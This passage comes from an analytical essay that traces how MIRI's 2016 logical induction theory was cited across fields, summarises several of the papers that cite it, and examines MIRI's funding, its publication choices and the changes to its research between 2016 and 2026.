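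None of these indexes systematically covers forum posts, so most of the 28 posts on LessWrong's list add nothing to the totals. Talks are also left out. For example, the announcement of a Cambridge talk on the work of Garrabrant and colleagues lists both the arXiv and abridged versions as references, but no citation count will include it. The talk was to explain the theory and discuss its implications for aligning AI systems with human values.

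### Ten papers by field

The count of ten includes papers that cite the preprint or the TARK paper, but not the TARK paper itself. Each paper's field is the field of its problem or, for a survey, of its intended readers. The grades are the same as before, with one rule added to make them easier to apply. A paper counts as an exposition only if it states the condition that no efficient trader can exploit the prices. A paper that describes the theory without this condition counts as a mention.

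| Field | Extension | Application | Exposition | Mention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Forecasting and prediction markets | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Mathematics | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Game and decision theory | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Language models | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Proof markets | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Universal induction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Logic and philosophy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
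| **All fields** | **1** | **3** | **1** | **5** | **10** |

Half of the papers only mention logical induction. The share among all citing papers is probably higher, because papers that use the theory heavily are easier to find than papers that cite it once in a list of related work.

The number of papers in each field depends on the rule used to classify them. One of the two mathematics papers is about AI safety, and the other belongs to a research programme of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. Kusum wrote the universal induction paper on a fellowship for AI safety research, and Kosoy thanks MIRI for supporting the work on forecasting. Counting these four papers as AI safety would give that field six of the ten. Logical induction has therefore reached several fields, but often through people funded or employed by AI safety organisations.

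Kosoy's acknowledgement is also relevant to counting MIRI's share because it confirms a financial tie to MIRI in 2017, though it does not include the title "research associate".

### Universal induction

Kusum's paper, from November 2026, is the most recent and most technical of the ten. It concerns Solomonoff induction, in which a predictor mixes all the hypotheses in some class and gives simpler ones more weight. In the ordinary version, the best predictor for a class of hypotheses is too hard to compute to belong to that class. Kusum uses the reflective oracles that also appear in Diffractor's work. With such an oracle, the best predictor does belong to the class, so hypotheses can refer to its forecasts.

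Let ξ(x) be the probability that this predictor gives to a string of bits x, and let ν be any hypothesis that one can compute from the predictor's forecasts. Kusum shows that

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−(K+C))·ν(x),

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν from the forecasts, and C is a constant. This has a simple interpretation as a bet. A gambler who accepts the predictor's odds and spreads money according to ν will have multiplied the initial stake by ν(x)/ξ(x) after seeing x. The inequality says that this ratio can never exceed 2^(K+C). A logical inductor also limits how much each trader can win, but here the limit comes from the way the predictor mixes its hypotheses, without any search for balancing prices.

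This leads to calibration. Suppose that events to which the predictor gives a probability of 30% actually happen 40% of the time, and consider a hypothesis that copies the predictor but raises these forecasts to 32.1%. The corresponding gambler's money grows by 7% each time such an event happens (0.321/0.3 = 1.07) and shrinks by 3% each time it doesn't (0.679/0.7 = 0.97). At a frequency of 40%, the money grows by an average of about 0.9% per forecast. If K + C were 100, the gambler would reach the ceiling of 2^100 after about 7,900 of these forecasts, so the predictor cannot go on making this mistake. A hypothesis that lowers the forecasts slightly rules out the opposite mistake.

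Kusum compares the result with two theorems about logical inductors from the 2016 preprint. According to the first, the average error of a logical inductor's prices keeps returning close to zero but may drift away in between. According to the second, the average error converges to zero if the inductor learns whether each sentence is true in time to price the next one. The second theorem needs this assumption because a logical inductor may have to wait a very long time for a proof. Kusum's predictor sees each bit before it forecasts the next, so its average error converges to zero whenever it makes enough forecasts of the relevant kind.

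Kusum also takes a definition from the preprint. A calibration test might need to select forecasts near 30%, but with sharp cutoffs at, say, 25% and 35%, the test would jump when a forecast crossed one of them. Garrabrant and his co-authors replaced each jump with a ramp of width δ. With δ = 0.01, a forecast of 25% gets a weight of 0, one of 25.5% gets 0.5, and one of 30% gets 1. They needed continuous tests because traders' orders must be continuous, while Kusum needs them because no program given only approximations of a real number can decide exactly which side of a cutoff the number is on.

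A literal reader of the rule could object to calling the paper a mention, because its calibration proof needs the borrowed definition. But the ramp is an ordinary piecewise-linear function that anyone could write down without the preprint, and the proof doesn't use traders, a market or any property of logical inductors.

Kusum builds more on Kosoy's extension than on the original theory. Kosoy constructed a new forecaster that learns any true partial model on a list. Kusum considers partial models that give lower and upper limits for the probability of the next bit, and proves that the existing predictor ξ learns them. One special case is the sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before it. In 2011, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that the ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn even this pattern.

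The new theorem also says how fast the predictor learns, which Kosoy's does not. Let d_t be the distance between the forecast at time t and the permitted range. Then

2·E[d_1² + d_2² + d_3² + …] ≤ (K + C)·ln 2,

where K is now the length of a program that computes the two limits. For K + C = 100, the expected number of forecasts more than ten percentage points outside the range is at most about 3,500, however long the sequence continues. A citation count for the 2016 preprint records Kusum's paper as one citation and gives no sign that its longest debt is to another paper in the same line of work.

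### Mathematics

Only one of the ten papers explains logical induction. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) is a survey that encourages mathematicians to work on the subject and describes its problems under headings such as logic, probability and algebra. Logical induction appears in the section on logic and game theory, which is about programs that can read each other's source code.

Suppose two such programs play the prisoner's dilemma once. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove, in Peano arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about a program that needs a proof about it. This follows from a theorem in logic due to Martin Löb, which states that if Peano arithmetic proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", it also proves φ. Let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If φ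 had a proof, each FairBot would find the proof it needs and cooperate, so φ would be true. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves φ, and both programs cooperate.

FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so a practical version that searches only up to some proof length may defect against an opponent that would have cooperated. Levine proposes logical inductors as a possible remedy. An agent could use the inductor's market price for "the opponent cooperates" to estimate how likely cooperation is before any proof is available.

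Levine states the criterion in a sentence but does not build such an agent. The open problem at the end of the section is how much longer the proof of φ can be than the proof of Löb's assumption about it. Readers could understand this problem without the paragraph on logical induction.

Logical induction is one of at least 79 references in the survey. In the next section, Levine returns to the limits of real reasoners and notes that exact Bayesian updating takes a great deal of computation. Levine points to theories of bounded rationality from economics, then explains active inference, an approach from neuroscience in which an agent approximates the Bayesian answer with a simpler family of beliefs. Levine does not mention logical inductors there, but does mention Wentworth and Eisenstat for newer work on whether different agents' concepts can be translated into one another.

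The other mathematics paper, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), mentions logical induction to distinguish its own approach from it. It continues a programme that Christiano, Neyman and Xu began in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). Mathematicians often estimate a quantity by treating two things as independent unless they have an argument that they aren't. Near one million, for example, about one number in 14 is prime. If whether n is prime were independent of whether n + 2 is prime, both would be prime in about one case in 190. But a large prime n is odd, so n + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to about one in 95. Further arguments, such as one about divisibility by 3, would change it again.

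Christiano and colleagues asked for a general procedure, called a heuristic estimator, that estimates a quantity from a set of such arguments. It should incorporate sound arguments without letting spurious ones distort the estimate. They found no existing method that met all their conditions. The 2024 paper adds the condition that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. This resembles the self-trust of a logical inductor, whose current prices match the prices it expects to assign later.

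A heuristic estimator would revise its estimate based on arguments about the quantity, whereas a logical inductor revises its prices based on which traders have done better on past sentences and need not have any argument about the sentence at hand. The 2024 paper calls the first kind of reasoning deductive and the second inductive. This comparison clearly describes a limitation of the 2016 theory, but the new condition does not depend on it, so the paper counts as a mention.

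### Markets, forecasts and decisions

All four extensions and applications are in the papers on markets and decisions, if Dragonevskiy's work on language models is included. One of these papers, by Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, contains the fullest restatement of the theory outside MIRI's own publications. They call logical induction the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty, and spend about three pages on the definitions, the algorithm and a sketch of the proof that traders cannot exploit it. They also use the construction for a new market.

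Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use a slightly different version of the algorithm, which cancels a trader's order if it could push losses past the trader's budget, whereas the preprint's version shrinks the order. They also point out that, unusually, a trader in a logical inductor submits a single plan for how many shares of everything it wants at every possible combination of prices. In an ordinary market, someone who wants to buy A only if B is cheap would watch the price of B and place orders one at a time. Because of these plans, the preprint relies on a fixed-point theorem, which their own market does not need.

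Later papers have begun to cite each other. Kusum cites Kosoy, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh cite Oesterheld and colleagues as another example of a market whose participants are programs. These citations are too few to form a separate literature, but they show that some authors learn about the approach from more than the 2016 preprint.

Carré and colleagues cite logical induction without using its criterion or algorithm, which is the more usual kind of citation. They propose a system in which people stake money on mathematical proofs. A sceptic can pay to challenge a step, and the claimant must then supply more detail or lose the stake. If the dispute continues, it ends at a level of detail that a computer can check. Their reference list also includes the economics of markets where sellers know more than buyers, Robin Hanson's work on prediction markets, and a textbook of elegant proofs.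 Logical induction is clearly related, since it also connects money to mathematical truth, but the participants in their system are human.

### AI safety

Both AI safety papers share an author with the 2016 preprint. Garrabrant wrote *Embedded Agency* (2019) with Demski, and Critch wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* with David Krueger. Bibliometric studies often exclude such self-citations. Excluding them here would reduce the ten papers to eight and leave none in AI safety, unless one reclassified papers from other fields.

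*Embedded Agency* is about agents that are part of the world they reason about, and so are smaller than it. One difficulty it describes is that an agent may know exactly which mathematical description fits its universe without knowing most of what follows from it. Demski and Garrabrant add that human mathematicians reason under this kind of uncertainty without special trouble. They present logical induction as an early attempt at a counterpart to Solomonoff induction that covers mathematical uncertainty.

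*Embedded Agency* is a close call, but it counts as a mention. The passage explains what problem the theory is meant to solve, and the paper cites several of the forum posts, but its argument that the problem exists and is hard does not depend on logical inductors. ARCHES, which notes what the theory still lacks, counts as a mention for similar reasons.

### Logic and philosophy

The most surprising entry in the table is the zero for logic and philosophy, because logical omniscience is an old problem in both fields. Researchers there still work on it, often with tools that predate 2016.

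Mercier and colleagues, who do not cite logical induction, start from two conditions proposed by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. A system of inductive logic should have a language rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and its probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir developed the best-known framework for such a language in 1982. It gives every true sentence of arithmetic a probability of 1 and every false one 0. A formula of arithmetic that defined these probabilities would therefore also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski had proved impossible. This puts the probabilities well beyond what a computer could calculate.

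Part of the trouble comes from Gaifman's condition, which requires the probability that every number has some property to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that all numbers up to n have it. The properties in the 2016 preprint imply that the limiting prices of a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic violate this condition. For each n, checking finitely many proofs is enough to prove that no proof of at most n symbols derives a contradiction from the axioms. The price of this claim therefore approaches 1, and so does the price of any finite number of these claims together. The claim for all n at once means that the axioms are consistent, and its limiting price stays below 1.

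Logical inductors keep their prices computable by giving up a condition that Gaifman and Snir considered essential. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh criticised this omission. Mercier and colleagues argue that no fully satisfying framework yet exists for computable probabilities over arithmetic. They don't discuss logical induction, though it would have been relevant, if only to explain why prices that are incoherent on every finite day do not meet their standard.

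*Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy* (2022) likewise finds no agreed solution to the problem of logical omniscience. It describes a partial solution that treats "A implies B" as a single sentence and assigns it a probability without regard to its inner structure, so a mathematician can be unsure whether the implication holds. But this still requires certainty about every tautology, including ones too long for anyone to check. A logical inductor can be uncertain about some tautologies on any given day, although the probabilities it assigns them must eventually approach 1.

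### What the list probably leaves out

*Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy* is one of seven works on closely related subjects that may cite logical induction. These seven are not among the ten because none is confirmed to cite it.

Three of the others are also in logic and philosophy. Richard Pettigrew's "Logical ignorance and logical learning" develops a Bayesian theory for people who do not know every logical truth. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) discusses what it could mean to assign a probability to an open conjecture, and quotes Gottlob Frege's complaint that numbers lack the uniformity that makes induction reliable elsewhere. *Elementary Logic in Linear Space* (2020) defines probabilities using a prover and a model checker with limited resources, so logically equivalent sentences can have different probabilities.

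The formal work by Christiano and colleagues probably cites logical induction. Mark Xu, one of its three authors, also wrote "An Intuitive Guide to Garrabrant Induction", so the group knew the theory. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) probably cites it too, since Pallavi Sudhir is one of its authors. The paper tests whether a language model's forecasts for related questions are consistent with each other, and measures violations partly by the arbitrage they would allow.

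The last is *Payment Channels with Proofs* (2025), which describes bets on whether someone will have a proof of a statement by a deadline. If Alice stakes 50 coins that Bob will have no proof and Bob stakes 10 that he will, the implied probability is 10/60, or one in six. Someone who has secretly found a proof will bet as much as possible, pushing the probability towards 1. The paper mentions an earlier, similar idea for a market in mathematical statements, which might be logical induction or a proof market such as that of Carré and colleagues.

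If all seven turned out to cite the theory, the total would rise to 17, and logic and philosophy would go from no papers to four, more than any other field. The zero in the table is therefore weak evidence that philosophers have ignored logical induction.

The list also leaves out at least 31 of the preprint's 39 citing papers, unless the 39 include duplicates. At most eight of the ten papers can be among the 39, since Kosoy and Oesterheld cite the TARK version. The number missing is probably higher, because the count of 39 may not include Levine's and Kusum's papers, which came out late in 2026. All ten listed papers are on arXiv, so the missing ones probably include more theses, books and journal articles, which would raise the counts for philosophy and economics in particular.

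Better searching would help only up to a point, because the theory goes by several names. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call it "Garrabrant induction" in their abstract, and Oesterheld and colleagues refer to logical omniscience instead in theirs. A search of abstracts for "logical induction" would miss both of these papers and Kosoy's, so at least three of the four extensions and applications.

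## Why did the work stay close to MIRI and its forums?

The work stayed only partly close to MIRI and its forums. MIRI's staff and affiliates wrote fewer than half of the tagged posts, though apparently everyone who extended or applied the theory in those posts had a tie to MIRI at some time. The ten citing papers come from seven fields, but six of the papers are linked to AI safety research through their subject, authors or funding.

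### Hopes and doubts in 2016

In autumn 2016 MIRI expected the preprint to reach academics. It held its yearly fundraiser partly on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, the discussion site of a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, and listed "Logical Induction" there first among its recent developments. With enough money, it hoped to hire more researchers on contract for early work on the theory and to spend more time on academic outreach. It would have been more confident about these plans with $1 million or more. By the end of October, 251 donors had given $589,248, and MIRI needed more donations in November and December to reach its basic target of $750,000.

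Gregory Lewis, who had criticised MIRI four years earlier for its lack of tangible results, asked in the comments whether the result would appear in a journal or at a conference. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that it was being submitted to journals. He wrote that MIRI did not want to recreate the academic pressure to publish, but that this paper looked both useful as research and "useful for sparking academic collaborations". The paper does not seem to have appeared in a journal.

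Lewis's doubts came from a review by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had just given MIRI $500,000. MIRI (2016) announced the grant on 6 September and called it the largest in its history. Open Philanthropy had also considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, but decided against it. It had asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and sent the written ones to its technical advisers and eight outside academics. Reviewers found most of the work nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at the foundation, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. The foundation still thought the agenda had little potential compared with other work it could fund, especially if deep learning led to transformative AI within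 20 years.

Logical induction was the fifth result, and the outside academics never saw it. MIRI had not written it up yet and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Paul Christiano, one of the advisers, heard a presentation and reviewed it. Two of the other four papers were earlier attempts at the same problem by Garrabrant and others. Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, told Lewis that both were easy results once someone was looking for them, and that one of the proofs had taken less than a week. He said the papers were valuable because they showed that two natural approaches were hard to reconcile, which led to logical induction. He had told the foundation in advance that there was only an 8% chance that outside reviewers would call one of these papers good on its own, and a 20% chance for the other.

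This did not persuade Lewis, who thought it more likely that MIRI was doing little good research than that reviewers had failed to understand it. If 100 hours did not convince Dewey, who had worked with MIRI before, collaborations with the wider field looked unlikely. Lewis conceded that the problem would probably fix itself if logical induction took off. Lewis also bet Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy would not view MIRI's research more favourably in its next review.

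Lewis lost about a year later. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because of a very positive review of logical induction by one machine-learning researcher. The foundation did not name the reviewer, but said other researchers regarded this person as outstanding. Nobody of similar standing had been so excited about MIRI's technical work before. Shulman asked Lewis to give the $1,000 to MIRI.

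The bet was about a funder's opinion, which improved less than the size of the grant suggests. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research because of most of its advisers' views, and had only become more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. When it gave another $2.65 million in 2019, it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. Logical induction therefore helped MIRI raise money, but the grants don't show that academics had started to work on it.

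### Would more papers have helped?

In 2018, people on the EA Forum argued about whether it was fair to judge MIRI by its publications. One critic pointed out that MIRI's website listed no journal article since 2015 and nothing in the proceedings of a prestigious AI conference. The critic thought this mattered for more than prestige, because other scholars can rely on a result and build on it only after peer review.

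Lewis, a self-described unorthodox donor to MIRI after losing the bet, partly defended its record. In computer science, conference papers count for at least as much as journal articles, and MIRI's site listed two papers from 2016 to 2018 at a leading conference on uncertainty in AI. Parts of the logical induction work had also appeared at TARK, a respectable but not top conference. Lewis had once roughly compared MIRI with computer scientists in Norway, who published 0.5 to 1 paper per person per year, and MIRI's rate seemed about equal. The critic answered that a few papers in two or three years was very little, and that groups with much smaller grants produced more.

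Another commenter rejected the test, arguing that MIRI existed partly to free researchers from the pressure to publish, so a funder should ask a trusted expert whether the work looks sensible and is making progress. The critic asked why a funder wouldn't consult at least two or three experts, since any one expert could be biased or miss something important. This is a reasonable objection to Open Philanthropy's 2017 decision, which depended heavily on one person's review.

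The preprint has about four times as many citations as the refereed TARK paper, so most people who cited the theory did not mind using a version that no referee had approved. If the lack of peer review had kept scholars away, they should have used the TARK paper more. Two of the four papers that extend or apply the theory cite the TARK version, but Kosoy wrote one and Demski co-wrote the other, and neither needed a referee's assurance about work by colleagues.

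MIRI's priorities help explain where its own follow-up work appeared. It tried to avoid problems that academics and companies were well placed to solve, so fewer academics worked on related problems. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, also complained that AI had no venue for papers whose main message is that their authors have become a little less confused about something. Such results tend to sound obvious once stated. Soares apologised for having written papers for academic publication that explained the original confusion poorly.

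If this explanation is right, MIRI's results should appear as forum posts, and papers should come mainly from people elsewhere. This is roughly what happened, since no paper that extends or applies the theory is by MIRI employees alone. But Mennen, Wentworth and Hobson, who were not on MIRI's staff, also posted on forums. A logician at a university could also have written a paper about the preprint regardless of MIRI's priorities.

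Open Philanthropy's 2016 review suggests two reasons why the work stayed close to MIRI. The first was MIRI's reputation: the foundation thought that MIRI often communicated in idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways, and that some mainstream AI researchers avoided technical work on AI risk for fear of being associated with MIRI. The second was that MIRI's work often fell between academic subfields, so few people had the right background to judge it. Either would make personal contact the main way into the subject, and many forum contributors did come through MIRI's summer school or internships. But those programmes selected people who were already interested in such problems, and some of them might have found the theory anyway.

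### What the theory cannot promise

The theory also has limits that would put off many potential users. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote in 2016 that logical inductors were not meant for practical use and had abysmal running times. They did expect one immediate use, in game theory and economics, where formal models often assume that people know every consequence of what they know. A logical inductor could replace such a person in the model. Oesterheld and colleagues considered something close to this but rejected it because of the problem with untaken actions. The 2016 algorithm also makes no decisions of its own.

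The price of every theorem approaches $1, so each theorem's price eventually stays above 90 cents. But the preprint proves that no program can calculate, for every theorem and every margin of error, a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1. A user therefore has no general way to find out how long to wait for a good answer.

Suppose there were such a program. Given any sentence φ, and a margin such as 10 cents or 1 cent, it names a day after which the price of φ stays within that margin of $1 if φ is a theorem. We could then run two searches at once:

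1. Look for a proof of φ.
2. Try smaller and smaller margins, and for each one look for a day after the program's deadline on which the price is still too low.

If φ is a theorem, the first search eventually finds a proof, and the second never finds anything because the price always meets its deadlines. If φ is not a theorem, the first search finds nothing, but the limiting price of φ is below $1 by non-dogmatism, so for some margin the price eventually misses the deadline and the second search succeeds. Together the searches would decide whether any given sentence of arithmetic is a theorem, which no program can do.

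The result applies to every logical inductor, so a better algorithm would not avoid it. It is consistent with Kosoy's bound from the forum, which limits how much a trader can earn from the market's mistakes but not how long the mistakes last. Garrabrant and his co-authors thought the trade-off between an inductor's running time and its convergence speed could be a good source of open problems. None of the later posts or papers described here determines that trade-off.

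In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger treated the missing upper limits and computing estimates as a research opportunity. They imagined a theory of bounded reasoning that could predict the outcomes of some machine-learning experiments well enough to make running them unnecessary. They also warned that such a theory would speed up machine learning in general, and were unsure whether it would make human extinction more or less likely. So even people who cared about AI safety might have had mixed feelings about improving logical induction in this direction.

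All four papers that extend or apply the theory avoid the original algorithm, either by leaving computation out or by using something simpler. This is what we would expect if these limits discouraged people.

An impractical theory can still attract a large literature. Solomonoff induction is even less practical than logical induction, because no program can compute it, yet Kusum was still proving theorems about it in 2026. Garrabrant and colleagues pointed out that statistics and machine learning now commonly use its basic method, which is to consult many experts, reward the accurate ones and penalise the complicated ones. They hoped that logical induction would provide a similar method for reasoning about mathematics. Solomonoff published his theory in 1964, so ten years may be too short a time to judge logical induction.

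People who wanted forecasts based on betting had other methods, such as defensive forecasting, and no strong reason to switch unless they needed probabilities for theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues noted that logical induction closely resembles a 2012 learning algorithm by Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, which also treats beliefs as prices in a prediction market.

### Influence without citations

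More people may have used the ideas than cited the paper. Soares argued in 2018 that the theorems and the algorithm mattered less than being able to write down any theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody could do a few years earlier. A reader who has absorbed this may think more clearly about AI without citing the paper. Soares compared MIRI's research to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who discovered much about electromagnetism but could not express it formally. Most scientists could ignore the notebooks until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations.

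Some evidence points to influence that citation counts miss. The positive review in 2017 helped raise Open Philanthropy's support from $500,000 for one year to an average of $1.25 million a year. An academic from outside AI and decision theory wrote in the 2016 discussion with Lewis that respect for MIRI's work was steadily rising in universities, and that capable people with ordinary academic backgrounds were coming to a discussion group in Cambridge. More recently, a MIRI employee described many of the agent foundations team's ideas as foundational to wider discussions of agency in AI.

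These are mostly impressions, several of them from people with a stake in MIRI. Lewis thought that outsiders could tell insights of this kind were valuable only if they led to good papers, esteem from other researchers or contacts with industry, and that this was also probably the only way for the insights to have any effect.

Soares's own account is also evidence against a large influence that citations miss. Soares said that machine-learning researchers were not using logical induction, and that most people in the field "look at us kind of funny" when MIRI's staff say they are excited about it. Soares also kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood why it did the research. Two years after the preprint, Soares saw few quiet admirers, despite having every reason to notice them. Citations probably miss some influence on people who talked to MIRI, but there is little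 sign that they miss much elsewhere.

### What changed, and when

MIRI changed its plans several times after 2016, and the dates of these changes make it possible to check whether follow-up work declined after them. The table below groups by period the ten tagged posts that extend or apply the theory. The list of tagged posts ends in March 2026.

| Period | Extensions and applications | By staff or affiliates |
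|---|---|---|
| September 2016 to December 2017 | 4 | 3 |
| January 2018 to 21 November 2018 | 1 | 0 |
| 22 November 2018 to August 2020 | 3 | 0 |
| September 2020 to June 2024 | 0 | 0 |
| July 2024 to March 2026 | 2 | 0 |

The third period starts with a policy Soares announced on 22 November 2018, under which MIRI would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. MIRI wanted to move quickly, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time. It also worried that an insight into making AI safe might help someone make AI more powerful.

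Soares illustrated this worry with two old pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks how large a computer's rounding errors could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so nobody could misuse it to speed up other work. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a picture, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. MIRI could not tell in advance which of these its own discoveries would resemble. Its researchers had noticed that they avoided some ideas for this reason, and reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group.

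Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get feedback from visitors, and people elsewhere working on the same problems would get less help. According to MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019), the policy applied to its research overall.

MIRI's staff kept posting about logical induction for almost two years after the November 2018 announcement, with at least three posts in the summer of 2020, which suggests that secrecy did not stop the follow-up work. Other public work on agent foundations, the wider programme that logical induction belongs to, also continued. Four days after the announcement, MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) listed several new alignment posts, including Diffractor's "When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well". In its fundraiser that year, MIRI pointed to further public results, though it called them relatively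 small.

These late staff posts were mostly essays, however, and secrecy might well have that effect, since researchers could go on discussing a published theory but keep new theorems to themselves. The timing counts against this explanation, because the last extension or application by MIRI's staff or affiliates appeared in 2017, most of a year before Soares announced the policy. But informal secrecy may have started earlier, since the closed retreats came before the announcement. The gap could also be chance, since there were only three such posts in the first period.

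A change in MIRI's research fits the dates a little better. MIRI (2017) announced that it was starting to explore new directions while continuing with agent foundations. The new work involved building software to test ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell. Soares explained that this let MIRI use good engineers from many backgrounds, whereas earlier it had only known how to make progress with an unusual kind of mathematician. One of its new researchers was Edward Kmett, a noted Haskell developer. MIRI already had these other plans when Open Philanthropy's large grant arrived in October 2017. After that, a lack of money no longer explains why MIRI did not hire more people to work on logical induction.

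The people who knew the theory best may also have got stuck. Garrabrant's last tagged application was the 2017 post on two major obstacles to using logical inductors for decisions. Neither had an easy solution, which would have given him a good reason to try something else.

MIRI's agent foundations team ended in 2024, too late to explain the decline, since nobody at MIRI had published a tagged post on logical induction for almost four years. MIRI explained in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that public communication and policy change were now its top priority because it had become more pessimistic about solving the alignment problem in time. In June, MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, no longer expected this type of research to yield significant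 results soon enough.

Losing the team must still have slowed its members down. Demski spent much of the first half of 2024 on the discussions that led to the split, and then on applying for grants and looking for a job. MIRI (2024) announced the split in a newsletter. In the LessWrong comments on it, one person trying to find the researchers a new home reported that a new network, AFFINE, had applied for funding for several of them and received only relatively small amounts. Other commenters thought the split could help, since the researchers could now set their own agenda and approach funders who disagreed with MIRI's politics. Demski's later "Market Logic" posts were the first extensions or applications on the tagged list in more than five years.

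None of these changes explains the lack of tagged extensions and applications between September 2020 and June 2024. A MIRI employee later recalled an ambitious research project in 2020 and 2021 that involved many people and led to essentially nothing. The project's timing matches the start of the gap, but the employee did not say whether Garrabrant or Demski took part. Demski, at least, could still publish and posted on counterfactuals in 2021.

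The papers follow a different pattern. One appeared in 2017, none in the next five years, and three, mostly by outsiders, between 2023 and 2026, after MIRI's staff had stopped posting about the theory. Four papers are a very small sample, but they give no sign that academic work depended on a steady supply of new results from MIRI.

The dates therefore give some support to the view that MIRI's own contributions declined because its research directions changed, and weaker support to the view that secrecy was a reason. They can't explain why so few other people took up the theory. Its technical limits, MIRI's reputation, the unfamiliar subject and the competing methods all existed in September 2016, and each would have kept outside interest low from the start. To find out which of these mattered, someone would have to ask researchers who might have used logical induction but didn't. Mercier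 and colleagues, for example, may have found the preprint unhelpful, or they may never have come across it.
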